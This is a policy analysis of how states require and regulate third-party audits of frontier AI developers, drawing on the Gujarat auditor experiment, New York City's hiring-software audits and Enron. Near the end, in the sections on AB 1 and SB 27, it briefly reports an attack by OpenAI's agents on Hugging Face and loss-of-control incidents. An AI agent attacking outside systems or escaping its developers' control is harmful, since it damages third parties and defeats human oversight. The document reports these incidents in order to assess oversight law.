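Required audits can uncover real problems, but an auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. The best experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors wrongly passed about 29 percent of pollution readings. That figure fell to about 5 percent when researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, none of which Illinois has done.

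### How a fixed fee can reward lenience

Although the auditor's fee in Illinois may not depend on the result, the auditor also cares about next year's contract.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier examples, pays its audit firm $1 million a year, of which $200,000 is profit. The firm hopes to keep the work for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance that Alder will replace the firm by 50 percentage points, the expected loss is:

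0.5 × 5 × $200,000 = $500,000

That is two and a half times the profit on this year's audit, even though this year's fee stays the same.

Auditors face pressure to be lenient even before they are hired. Alder can ask three firms how they would interpret "material deviation" and hire the one with the most lenient answer. Other developers can learn from the published reports which firms are strict. An auditor can win business this way without lying, because the act's undefined terms allow a generous reading. A firm that plans to check very little can also charge less.

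A developer that wants customers and investors to trust its report may instead prefer an auditor known for being strict. But this incentive works only if readers can tell a strict audit from a lenient one, which is hard when the developer has redacted the evidence.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

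The system's formal rules were strict. The regulator certified auditors and could withdraw the certificate of any auditor who filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Even so, factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements. Some auditors apparently invented their readings.

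The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial in 2009 and 2010. The sample was 473 factories around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. In 240 of them, the old system continued. The other 233 had a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a few weeks and without warning.
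- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

The researchers also measured auditors' honesty under the old system by having engineers repeat readings at some of those factories near the end of the trial. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

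Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the factories with the new system, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better choice of firms. This is encouraging, because some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial. But the new system did not end false reporting, and suspiciously many readings were still just below the limit.

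About six months after the last audits, factories with the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The drop was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The estimate is somewhat fragile, since it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

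Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. It rarely took severe action against factories slightly over the limit, but often threatened to close those at more than ten times the limit or cut off their power, so the worst polluters had the most to lose from an honest report. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

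### From 473 factories to a dozen AI companies

Illinois has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat, and it has fewer formal safeguards now than Gujarat had before the experiment. Illinois does not certify auditors or limit how long they can work for one developer. But several differences between the two affect how well the remedy would work in Illinois.

Pollution is easier to check than compliance with a frontier AI framework. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers. A second auditor could also confirm from Alder's logs that a filter started 50 hours late, and well-kept logs, unlike pollution, do not change between visits. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether the delay was "material", so conflicting audits would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than conflicting pollution readings.

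Random assignment also works better with many auditors. The experiment had 42 active audit firms in its first year. If only three firms could audit frontier developers, a developer could try to stay on good terms with all three.

A small market may help because an auditor's reputation matters more when everyone knows everyone else. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator. They cite a study of credit ratings, another market with few firms. The study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

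Finally, honest audits changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the factories. The penalties in Illinois are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. Truthful reports might therefore change a developer's behaviour less than they changed that of the dirtiest factories, unless bad publicity made up for the small penalties.

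### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of AI software that scores or selects job applicants. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for racial and gender bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not require any particular result.

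Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, for example by counting for more than any other factor in a decision. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they contacted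 the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

Several auditors told researchers in a related study that some employers had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A report of possible bias could help a rejected applicant sue, which an employer might fear more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market fell below that. The good results may therefore reflect which audits employers chose to publish more than how the software performs.

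The published audits also had serious weaknesses. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 they could find up to November 2024. In 83 percent, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. At least one audit used randomly generated scores for invented applicants. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. They found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, almost all by the same auditor as the year before.

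The auditors had a lot of freedom. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let an auditor leave out data from certain periods, as long as the report discloses this. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring decision.

City officials did little to correct these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's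 hotline never reached the department. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

### Could AI developers avoid SB 315 in the same way?

Illinois has closed the easiest escape route from the New York law but shares several of its other weaknesses.

| Feature | Local Law 144 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Employers whose software has enough influence on decisions, which they judge themselves | Developers above fixed thresholds for computing and revenue |
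| Where the report goes | The employer's website | The developer's website and two state bodies |
| Who holds the evidence | Often a software supplier outside the law's reach | The developer, which must give the auditor access |
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer | The developer |
| Minimum standard for the result | None | None |

A developer cannot avoid SB 315 by claiming that its model has little influence on decisions. Large developers must also file disclosure statements, which will give officials a list of companies that should send an audit report, so they can ask about any that are missing.

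A company close to the threshold of 10^26 operations could understate how much computing it used, since no state body measures this. But the best-known developers could not plausibly claim to be too small for the law to cover.

Location also matters less in Illinois. DCWP guidance exempts jobs outside New York City and fully remote jobs at employers with no office there. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the software for jobs in the city. By contrast, the audit clause in SB 315 does not exempt particular models or customers.

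Alder would still be tempted to hide an audit report of a serious failure, because publishing it could lead to a penalty from the Attorney General and lawsuits under other laws. It might prefer to risk a $1 million penalty for not publishing, although state officials would probably notice. Alder would be safer choosing a lenient auditor, negotiating softer wording or redacting the worst details.

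The Comptroller's findings on the 32 audits in New York show that officials can easily check whether a report has arrived but may not recognise a poor one. Illinois officials could have the same problem, and they may also have to judge reports from redacted copies.

### Enron and the oversight of accountants

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with the large accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron.

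The case also shows the limits of reputation as a check on auditors. Enron hid debts and inflated its profits before it went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Those fees were less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole could have survived without them. But Enron was a very important client for the Houston partners who audited it, and they approved its accounts despite the danger to Andersen's reputation.

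In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost almost all its clients and employees. Its collapse left only four very large accounting firms, which made it harder for regulators to threaten to close any of them. That problem would be worse in a field with only two or three qualified auditors.

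Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. At listed companies, independent board members now choose the auditor, and the partner in charge of an audit must change after five years.

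The company still pays its auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, had supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any market that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

Inspection has not made financial audits reliable. PCAOB inspectors found that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for some part of its opinion. The rate across all audits may be lower, since inspectors often choose riskier ones. Still, the figure suggests that many weak audits would have gone unnoticed without inspectors.

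### What would each remedy cost?

Illinois could change who chooses the auditor, who pays, how long the auditor stays or who checks the work. The rough costs below assume a dozen developers and $1 million per audit, or $12 million a year.

If the state assigned auditors, Alder could not shop for a lenient firm or dismiss a strict one. Running the system might take only one or two officials. The main objection is that the state could choose badly, for example by sending a firm with no expertise in biology, and Alder would have to reveal its security weaknesses to people it had not chosen. The state could reduce these risks by choosing from a list of qualified firms and letting a developer reject a firm for a good reason.

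With pooled fees, developers would pay into a fund and the state would pay the auditors. The fund would need about $12 million a year, which developers would have to spend on thorough audits anyway, plus some administrative costs. Setting the fee would be difficult. If it is too low, auditors will skip work, and a flat rate would not suit both a company with two models and one with 40. The fund would also have to cover computing costs, or auditors might depend on free API credits like those OpenAI gave METR. A simpler first step would be to make developers publish what they pay for audits, which SB 315 does not require. A $50,000 audit would then be an obvious warning sign, as the cheap reports were in Gujarat.

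Mandatory rotation would require developers to change auditors after a fixed period. The European Union generally requires this for listed companies after ten years, with some extensions. If a new AI auditor spent a quarter of its first audit learning how the company worked, rotation every three years would cost a dozen developers about $1 million a year in total. But a new auditor is more likely to miss something, and a small field may not have enough firms to rotate among. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, probably because an auditor known to be lenient could always find another factory to audit.

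In a system of re-checks, a second team would repeat part of each audit without warning. Repeating a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, would cost about $2.4 million a year. Re-checks would also require more specialists, who are already scarce, and expose developers' secrets to more people. The second team might also become friendly with the auditors it checks. Re-checks would work best for verifying facts, such as whether a safety test took place before a release.

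Making auditors liable for careless work would give them a reason to be strict. They would need insurance, at a price nobody knows yet, and would raise their fees to cover it. The main objection is that liability could drive away the small nonprofits with the most expertise. It would also work poorly for the largest risks, because few audit firms could pay for a billion-dollar disaster. Capping liability at ten times the fee, or $10 million for a $1 million audit, would make insurance easier to get while keeping careless work expensive.

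Finally, a public body could inspect the auditors, publish its findings and ban those who did poor work. The PCAOB had a budget of about $385 million in 2024, but it oversees the auditors of thousands of companies. Eight inspectors at $250,000 each would cost $2 million a year and might be enough for a dozen developers. The main objection is that the state may not be able to hire inspectors who know more than the auditors. Illinois also lets a developer forbid its auditor to keep notes or copies, so the state would have to make developers preserve the evidence inspectors need. California has started with a more basic step, a register of AI auditors.

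These remedies work better together. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor whom nobody checks could take a higher fee without doing better work. If companies still choose their auditors, a reputation for lenience helps an auditor win clients even with re-checks. A randomly assigned auditor will not do the work if the fee is too low to cover it.

The most practical combination for Illinois may be re-checks and a single three-year term that neither side could end early without good cause. The auditor could not lose the job over a harsh report or win another term with a favorable one, and would have time to learn how the company works. On the estimates above, this would cost about $3.4 million a year, or less than $300,000 per developer. A developer could still choose a lenient firm at the start, so the re-checks would matter most in the first year.

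Illinois would need to amend the act to do this. The General Assembly has directed the state's emergency management agency to report every year from 1 January 2029 and to recommend any changes to the law. But because the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, the agency may have few audit reports to draw on for its first report.

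## How will states decide who may audit?

Illinois requires audits but does not approve the auditors. California will designate and register AI auditors under SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, but it does not require any developer to hire one. A New York bill would require both a yearly audit and state approval of auditors, and a new California bill would let the state choose who examines the largest developers.

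| Measure | Status | Must large developers undergo an examination? | Who chooses the examiner? | State approval of examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | None |
| California, SB 813 | Law | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | Optional designation as an expert |
| California, AB 1405 | Law | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | Compulsory registration from 2029 |
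| New York, S. 10373 | Bill | Yes, yearly | The developer | Compulsory accreditation from 2029 |
| California, AB 1 | Bill | Yes | The state | The state assigns them |

### SB 813 and the expert auditors

SB 813 creates a status for expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must at least consider whether an applicant:

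- assesses the risks of AI systems and identifies the metrics and methods behind its assessments
- employs or engages people with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- stays independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it

An IVO may accept payment from the company it audits at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This could rule out suspiciously low or high fees, but only once there have been enough audits to establish a market rate.

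Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether to accept them. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They have to take account of six problems:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
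- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organization's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

The last of these matters most for model weights. If the firm that audited Alder, the fictional developer, left its notes on the emergency account on an unprotected laptop, it could lose its designation even if nobody stole the notes. Illinois lets a developer impose security rules on its auditor by contract, but no state body there can act against an auditor that breaks them.

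California's documentation rule could conflict with Illinois practice. A developer in Illinois may forbid its auditor to keep notes or copies, and an IVO that accepted those terms might struggle to show California that its records were adequate. The IVO might satisfy both states by leaving the evidence with the developer and keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each file.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO itself, not the companies it has examined. In it, the IVO must summarise its standards and methods, describe changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and update its application. The IVO may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information but must keep the full text for five years.

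### What a designation is worth

SB 813 expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The "new audit requirements" mentioned in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) apply to auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

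A developer might still want an audit because it could help in court. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the audit would not by itself protect the developer from liability. Suppose a patient sues Alder after its model helps criminals attack a hospital. Alder could show the court an audit of its safeguards, and the patient could reply that the auditors never tested the safeguard that failed.

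The clause is loosely written. It refers to the fact that an audit took place, not to its result, so the patient could presumably use a critical report against Alder. It also does not require the auditor to be an IVO. It is unclear which standards the agency will have "identified", because the act requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards but not to adopt any.

A designation could also help an auditor in Illinois, where it would be good evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that SB 315 requires. But SB 813 sets no date for the first designation, so an Illinois developer hiring its first auditor in early 2028 may have no IVOs to choose from.

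### The standards that SB 813 lost

Summaries of SB 813 that mention a "California AI Standards and Safety Commission" describe an earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed in July. The seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards: a minimum for complying with state law, and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded it. Committee amendments would have extended the minimum standard to the design of internal controls.

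The Alliance for Secure AI supported the commission because technical rules written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect, whereas a standing body could update them. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or would in practice bind companies without the usual rulemaking safeguards. TechNet, a trade association, warned of a growing patchwork of state approaches, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

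The final version of SB 813 dropped the commission and both sets of standards and gave the remaining work to an existing agency. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and the final one 37 to 0. The change addressed the Chamber's objection about expertise, but it also removed the standards, which would have helped Illinois most. Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and nobody has yet written any for frontier AI. SB 813 will help identify competent auditors, but it doesn't specify how many records they should examine or what counts as a material deviation.

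### AB 1405 and the register

Registration will be compulsory, unlike IVO designation. The Government Operations Agency must open an AI Auditor Registry on its website by 1 January 2029, according to the legislature's digest of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit".

A registered auditor pays a yearly fee, gives the agency information for publication and displays its registration number on advertisements for covered audits. Each audit report must contain a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the act. The digest mentions no test of skill, so a registered firm might know little about frontier models. A developer looking for expertise would need to check whether the firm was also an IVO.

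**Independence.** An auditor may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. It also may not conduct an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. This relationship ban is broader than the Illinois ban on a "financial interest". For example, a large consulting contract could disqualify an auditor in California, but it is unclear whether Illinois prohibits one.

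The rule on jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from working for the audited company for 12 months afterwards. Under the final version, an auditor could start discussing a job with the developer within days of finishing an audit. The hope of such a job could make an auditor lenient even if nobody mentioned it during the audit. However, few people have the necessary skills, and some might refuse to become auditors if a long ban closed off the best-paid jobs in the field.

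Anyone can report a registered auditor through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement body. An auditor removed from the register could no longer sell covered audits. Auditors also may not retaliate against employees for protected whistleblowing, which matters because a junior employee may be the only person outside the developer who knows that the lead auditor softened a finding.

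The digest does not mention routine inspections of auditors' work. Neither the developer nor the auditor has much reason to complain about a lenient audit, so if the agency waits for complaints, it may miss as many problems as New York City did with its audits of hiring software.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but those that meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules on independence and on reporting information. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the act, it must notify the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy. The board then investigates and tells the agency what it found and what action it took.

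The exemption spares accountants from two overlapping sets of professional rules. It also gives an advantage to the large accounting firms that will probably lead many Illinois audits. But the board's experience is with financial work. The board could readily investigate an undisclosed conflict of interest, but it would probably need outside help to judge whether an auditor had ignored a flaw in a test of a model's biological weapons risk.

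AB 1405 partly addresses an objection that its own opponents raised. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA argued that auditors should face consequences for misconduct and work to clear standards, and called the existing AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection inferred from the letter that the main obstacle to audit requirements was the lack of rules on who could audit and how. By July 2026, California had not enacted any of the AI audit requirements proposed for frontier models, health software, companion chatbots and other systems. AB 1405's register supplies rules on auditors' conduct, so future opponents of an audit requirement will have to rely more on the lack of auditing standards and the shortage of auditors.

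### A year of audits before the register

The Illinois audit duty begins a year before California has to open its register.

| Date | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Most of SB 315 takes effect | SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 January 2028 | Audit duty begins | Criteria for IVOs are due |
| 1 January 2029 | Second year of audits begins | Register is due; ban on unregistered auditors begins |

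During 2028, an auditor could therefore examine a developer in San Francisco without registering anywhere. The first Illinois reports will probably influence how later auditors work, and California will have had no formal way to exclude a careless firm.

The changeover could also interrupt audits. Suppose Alder hires a firm in October 2028 for an audit that lasts until March 2029. If the agency opens the register on the last permitted day and takes six weeks to process an application, the firm might have to stop work from 1 January until mid-February. Illinois sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the delay alone would not break Illinois law, but the public would wait longer for the report. The agency could avoid this by opening the register in mid-2028.

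### Would an Illinois audit count as a covered audit in California?

A developer subject to Illinois law may require its auditor to read sensitive records on the company's premises, and several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. Whether the auditor must then register in California depends on the meaning of "covered AI audit". SB 813 defines it as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI model "that are necessary for compliance with state law". SB 813 and AB 1405 are designed to work together, so the phrase presumably has the same meaning in both.

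In a California statute, "state law" most naturally means California law. An auditor hired to check compliance with the Illinois act could therefore argue that the California statute does not cover the audit.

But the definition depends on what the controls are for, and the same control can help a developer comply with both states' laws. California also requires Alder to follow its own frontier AI framework. If Alder uses one framework in both states, and it includes a promise that two people will approve every copy of Alder's weights, the approval rule is necessary for compliance in both. An auditor who assesses that rule for an Illinois report is also assessing a control that California law requires Alder to operate. This seems the better reading, and under it the definition would cover most Illinois audits of developers that California also regulates.

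The case for coverage is weaker if the auditor works from Chicago and never enters California, or if a control appears only in a separate Illinois framework. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt regulations, which could settle both points. Until then, an auditor of a California company would be wise to register rather than risk a million-dollar contract on how two words are interpreted.

The same definition might also cover other security work. For example, an accounting firm that prepares a SOC 2 report on the systems holding Alder's weights may test the access controls that Alder promises in its framework. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating would probably fall outside the definition, because it measured a trend and did not assess controls.

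### Virginia's study and New York's bill

Virginia has chosen to study licensing first, through HB 797 and SB 384. A study could count the people qualified to do this work, a figure the field lacks. But it cannot show how audits go wrong in practice, and it gives firms little reason to train auditors. Illinois will start producing evidence from actual audits in 2028, so states that wait can at least learn from its first reports.

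New York's bill, *S. 10373* (2026), is closer to the Illinois law. It would add a yearly review by a "third party verifier" to the RAISE Act. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on 15 May, and it went to the Committee on Internet and Technology. New York's two-year legislative term ends with 2026, so he would have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.

The office that administers the RAISE Act would have to set up an accreditation system for verifiers by 1 July 2028, and from 1 January 2029 developers could hire only accredited verifiers. Until then, a developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. To qualify for accreditation, a verifier would need expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models. The office could revoke accreditation and bar a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer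 for a period after leaving the verifier, a restriction that California considered and dropped.

The bill would also correct several weaknesses of the Illinois audit:

- The verifier would report "any instances of noncompliance", not just material deviations.
- It would say where a framework needs more clarity and detail. A promise that a company "may also solicit external expert input" could therefore attract criticism even though the company had not broken it.
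- The Attorney General and the state office could inspect the unredacted report on request.
- The verifier, and not the developer, would publish the summary, within 60 days of finishing the report.
- State rules would set the minimum access that developers must give and the minimum contents of a report.

The bill requires publication of a summary but not of a redacted report, so the public would see less than in Illinois in that respect. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier. Accreditation would exclude incompetent firms, but a developer could look for the most lenient firm on the list. In Gujarat, state-certified auditors submitted false pollution readings, so accreditation would work only if the office checked verifiers' work and withdrew accreditation from those who did it badly.

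### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would rewrite and strengthen SB 53. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for a report to the state. The public learned about these incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them.

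The bill would cover more models and a different group of companies. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the new threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current one. The 10,000 chips that would need almost four months to reach the current threshold would reach the new one in about 12 days. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would therefore have the full set of duties, which SB 53 does not impose on it.

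Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. These risks would include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and alert an authority within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

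For large developers, the main change under AB 1 would be "embedded evaluators", whom the state would assign to oversee each company. Anthropic already gives a six-member METR team employee-like access, but it chose METR and could end the arrangement. AB 1 would not let a developer choose its evaluators or end their assignment. Evaluators who work inside the company could also examine a decision as it is being made, whereas an annual auditor might read about it a year later.

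Staffing would be difficult. If a dozen developers each had a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, the state would need 72 evaluators, almost three times METR's technical staff. Evaluators who work alongside the same engineers every day may also come to share their point of view, so the state might need to move them between companies. But each move would expose the developers' secrets to more people.

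The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one. These could include orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). SB 53, by contrast, lets the state seek a penalty only after a violation. A mistaken order could be expensive. If it left 100,000 rented chips idle for a week at $2 an hour each, the rent would come to $33.6 million, although the developer could use the chips for other work. The office would also need people who could tell a real emergency from a false alarm within hours, and the evaluators inside the company would be an obvious source of advice.

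Bauer-Kahan's summary lists no new duty to protect model weights. Because AB 1 builds on SB 53, developers would presumably still have to describe their security practices and follow them, but not meet any minimum level of protection. According to the summary, the wider reporting rules would cover recent loss-of-control incidents, but it does not mention thefts by people. Unless the bill also changes the injury test, Alder still would not have to report a contractor's theft of its weights if nobody had yet been hurt.

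### SB 27 and a minimum for safety

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. It would limit the share of computing that the largest developers can use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to speed up that research. It would also let the Office of Emergency Services set a minimum share of computing for safety and security from July 2027. The bill does not fix that share. If the office chose 10 percent, a developer with 100,000 chips would have to devote the equivalent of 10,000 of them to safety and security.

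Such a minimum could support a lot of safety testing, but it would do less to protect model weights. Two-person approval, background checks and locked server rooms require staff and equipment but hardly any computing. A developer could meet the minimum and still have an unencrypted copy of its best model in a forgotten backup.

Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between research, safety and customers. Anthropic withdrew a similar question from METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they criticise its checks as too weak and slow. Independent verification of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap on research computing, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. Each developer could also choose how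 to measure its computing, so it could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. A verifier might then confirm figures that were correctly calculated using a misleading method.

### Support, objections and prospects

Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor both bills. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta recently sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. Supporters argue that competition stops companies from slowing down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the launch of SB 27 that companies largely neglect basic safety practices because they fear falling behind.

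Mowshowitz endorses both bills, though he expects AB 1's technical problems to need fixing. He says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year ago, because he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He reports that some OpenAI employees support both bills, and that one, who posts as Roon, likes AB 1 but is uneasy about limiting research to a fixed share of computing. He also expects critics to say the bills favour the leading companies, and replies that the bills' main restrictions would apply only to those companies.

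The objections to SB 813 are stronger against AB 1 and SB 27. A state office would have to make technical judgements about the most advanced models, and its orders would bind companies that operate worldwide. Companies could also face conflicting orders if other states adopted similar powers. Congress might override both bills, since a draft federal law would block states from regulating model development for three years and have a federal body license IVOs instead.

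The legislature begins its regular work on 4 January 2027, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, Newsom's successor, will decide whether to sign the bills it passes. SB 27 has the tighter schedule because its limits on research are meant to start on 1 April 2027, but an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. To meet the April date, the legislature would have to pass SB 27 as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

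## Could federal law replace the state requirements?

Congress could replace most of the state requirements but has not done so. Two proposals in the House of Representatives would block states from enforcing laws like SB 315 and create federal audits instead. The Trump administration opposes state laws on AI developers, but it cannot repeal them by executive order. Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors, but that promise does not change their duties under state law.

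### What can override a state law?

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law preempts, or displaces, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or if federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state rules.

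If Congress required an AI audit every two years and did not mention state law, Illinois's yearly audit requirement would probably remain in force, because a developer could comply with both. If Congress instead prohibited developers from showing private auditors how they protect their model weights, Illinois could no longer require that disclosure.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can displace state law only if it rests on power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and no statute gives the president a general power to cancel state AI laws. A company's voluntary commitment to the White House has even less effect on state law, because it does not release the company from its legal duties.

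### The administration's campaign against state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The administration then looked for other ways to pressure states. Its plan from the same month called for revising federal funding based on a state's AI climate, as summarised in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*.

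In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. The order also put some broadband funding at risk for states with such laws and called for draft federal legislation to preempt them.

Without a federal AI statute to rely on, a lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 would probably need a constitutional argument. Challengers could argue, for example, that the state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sales even though most of the costs fell on producers in other states.

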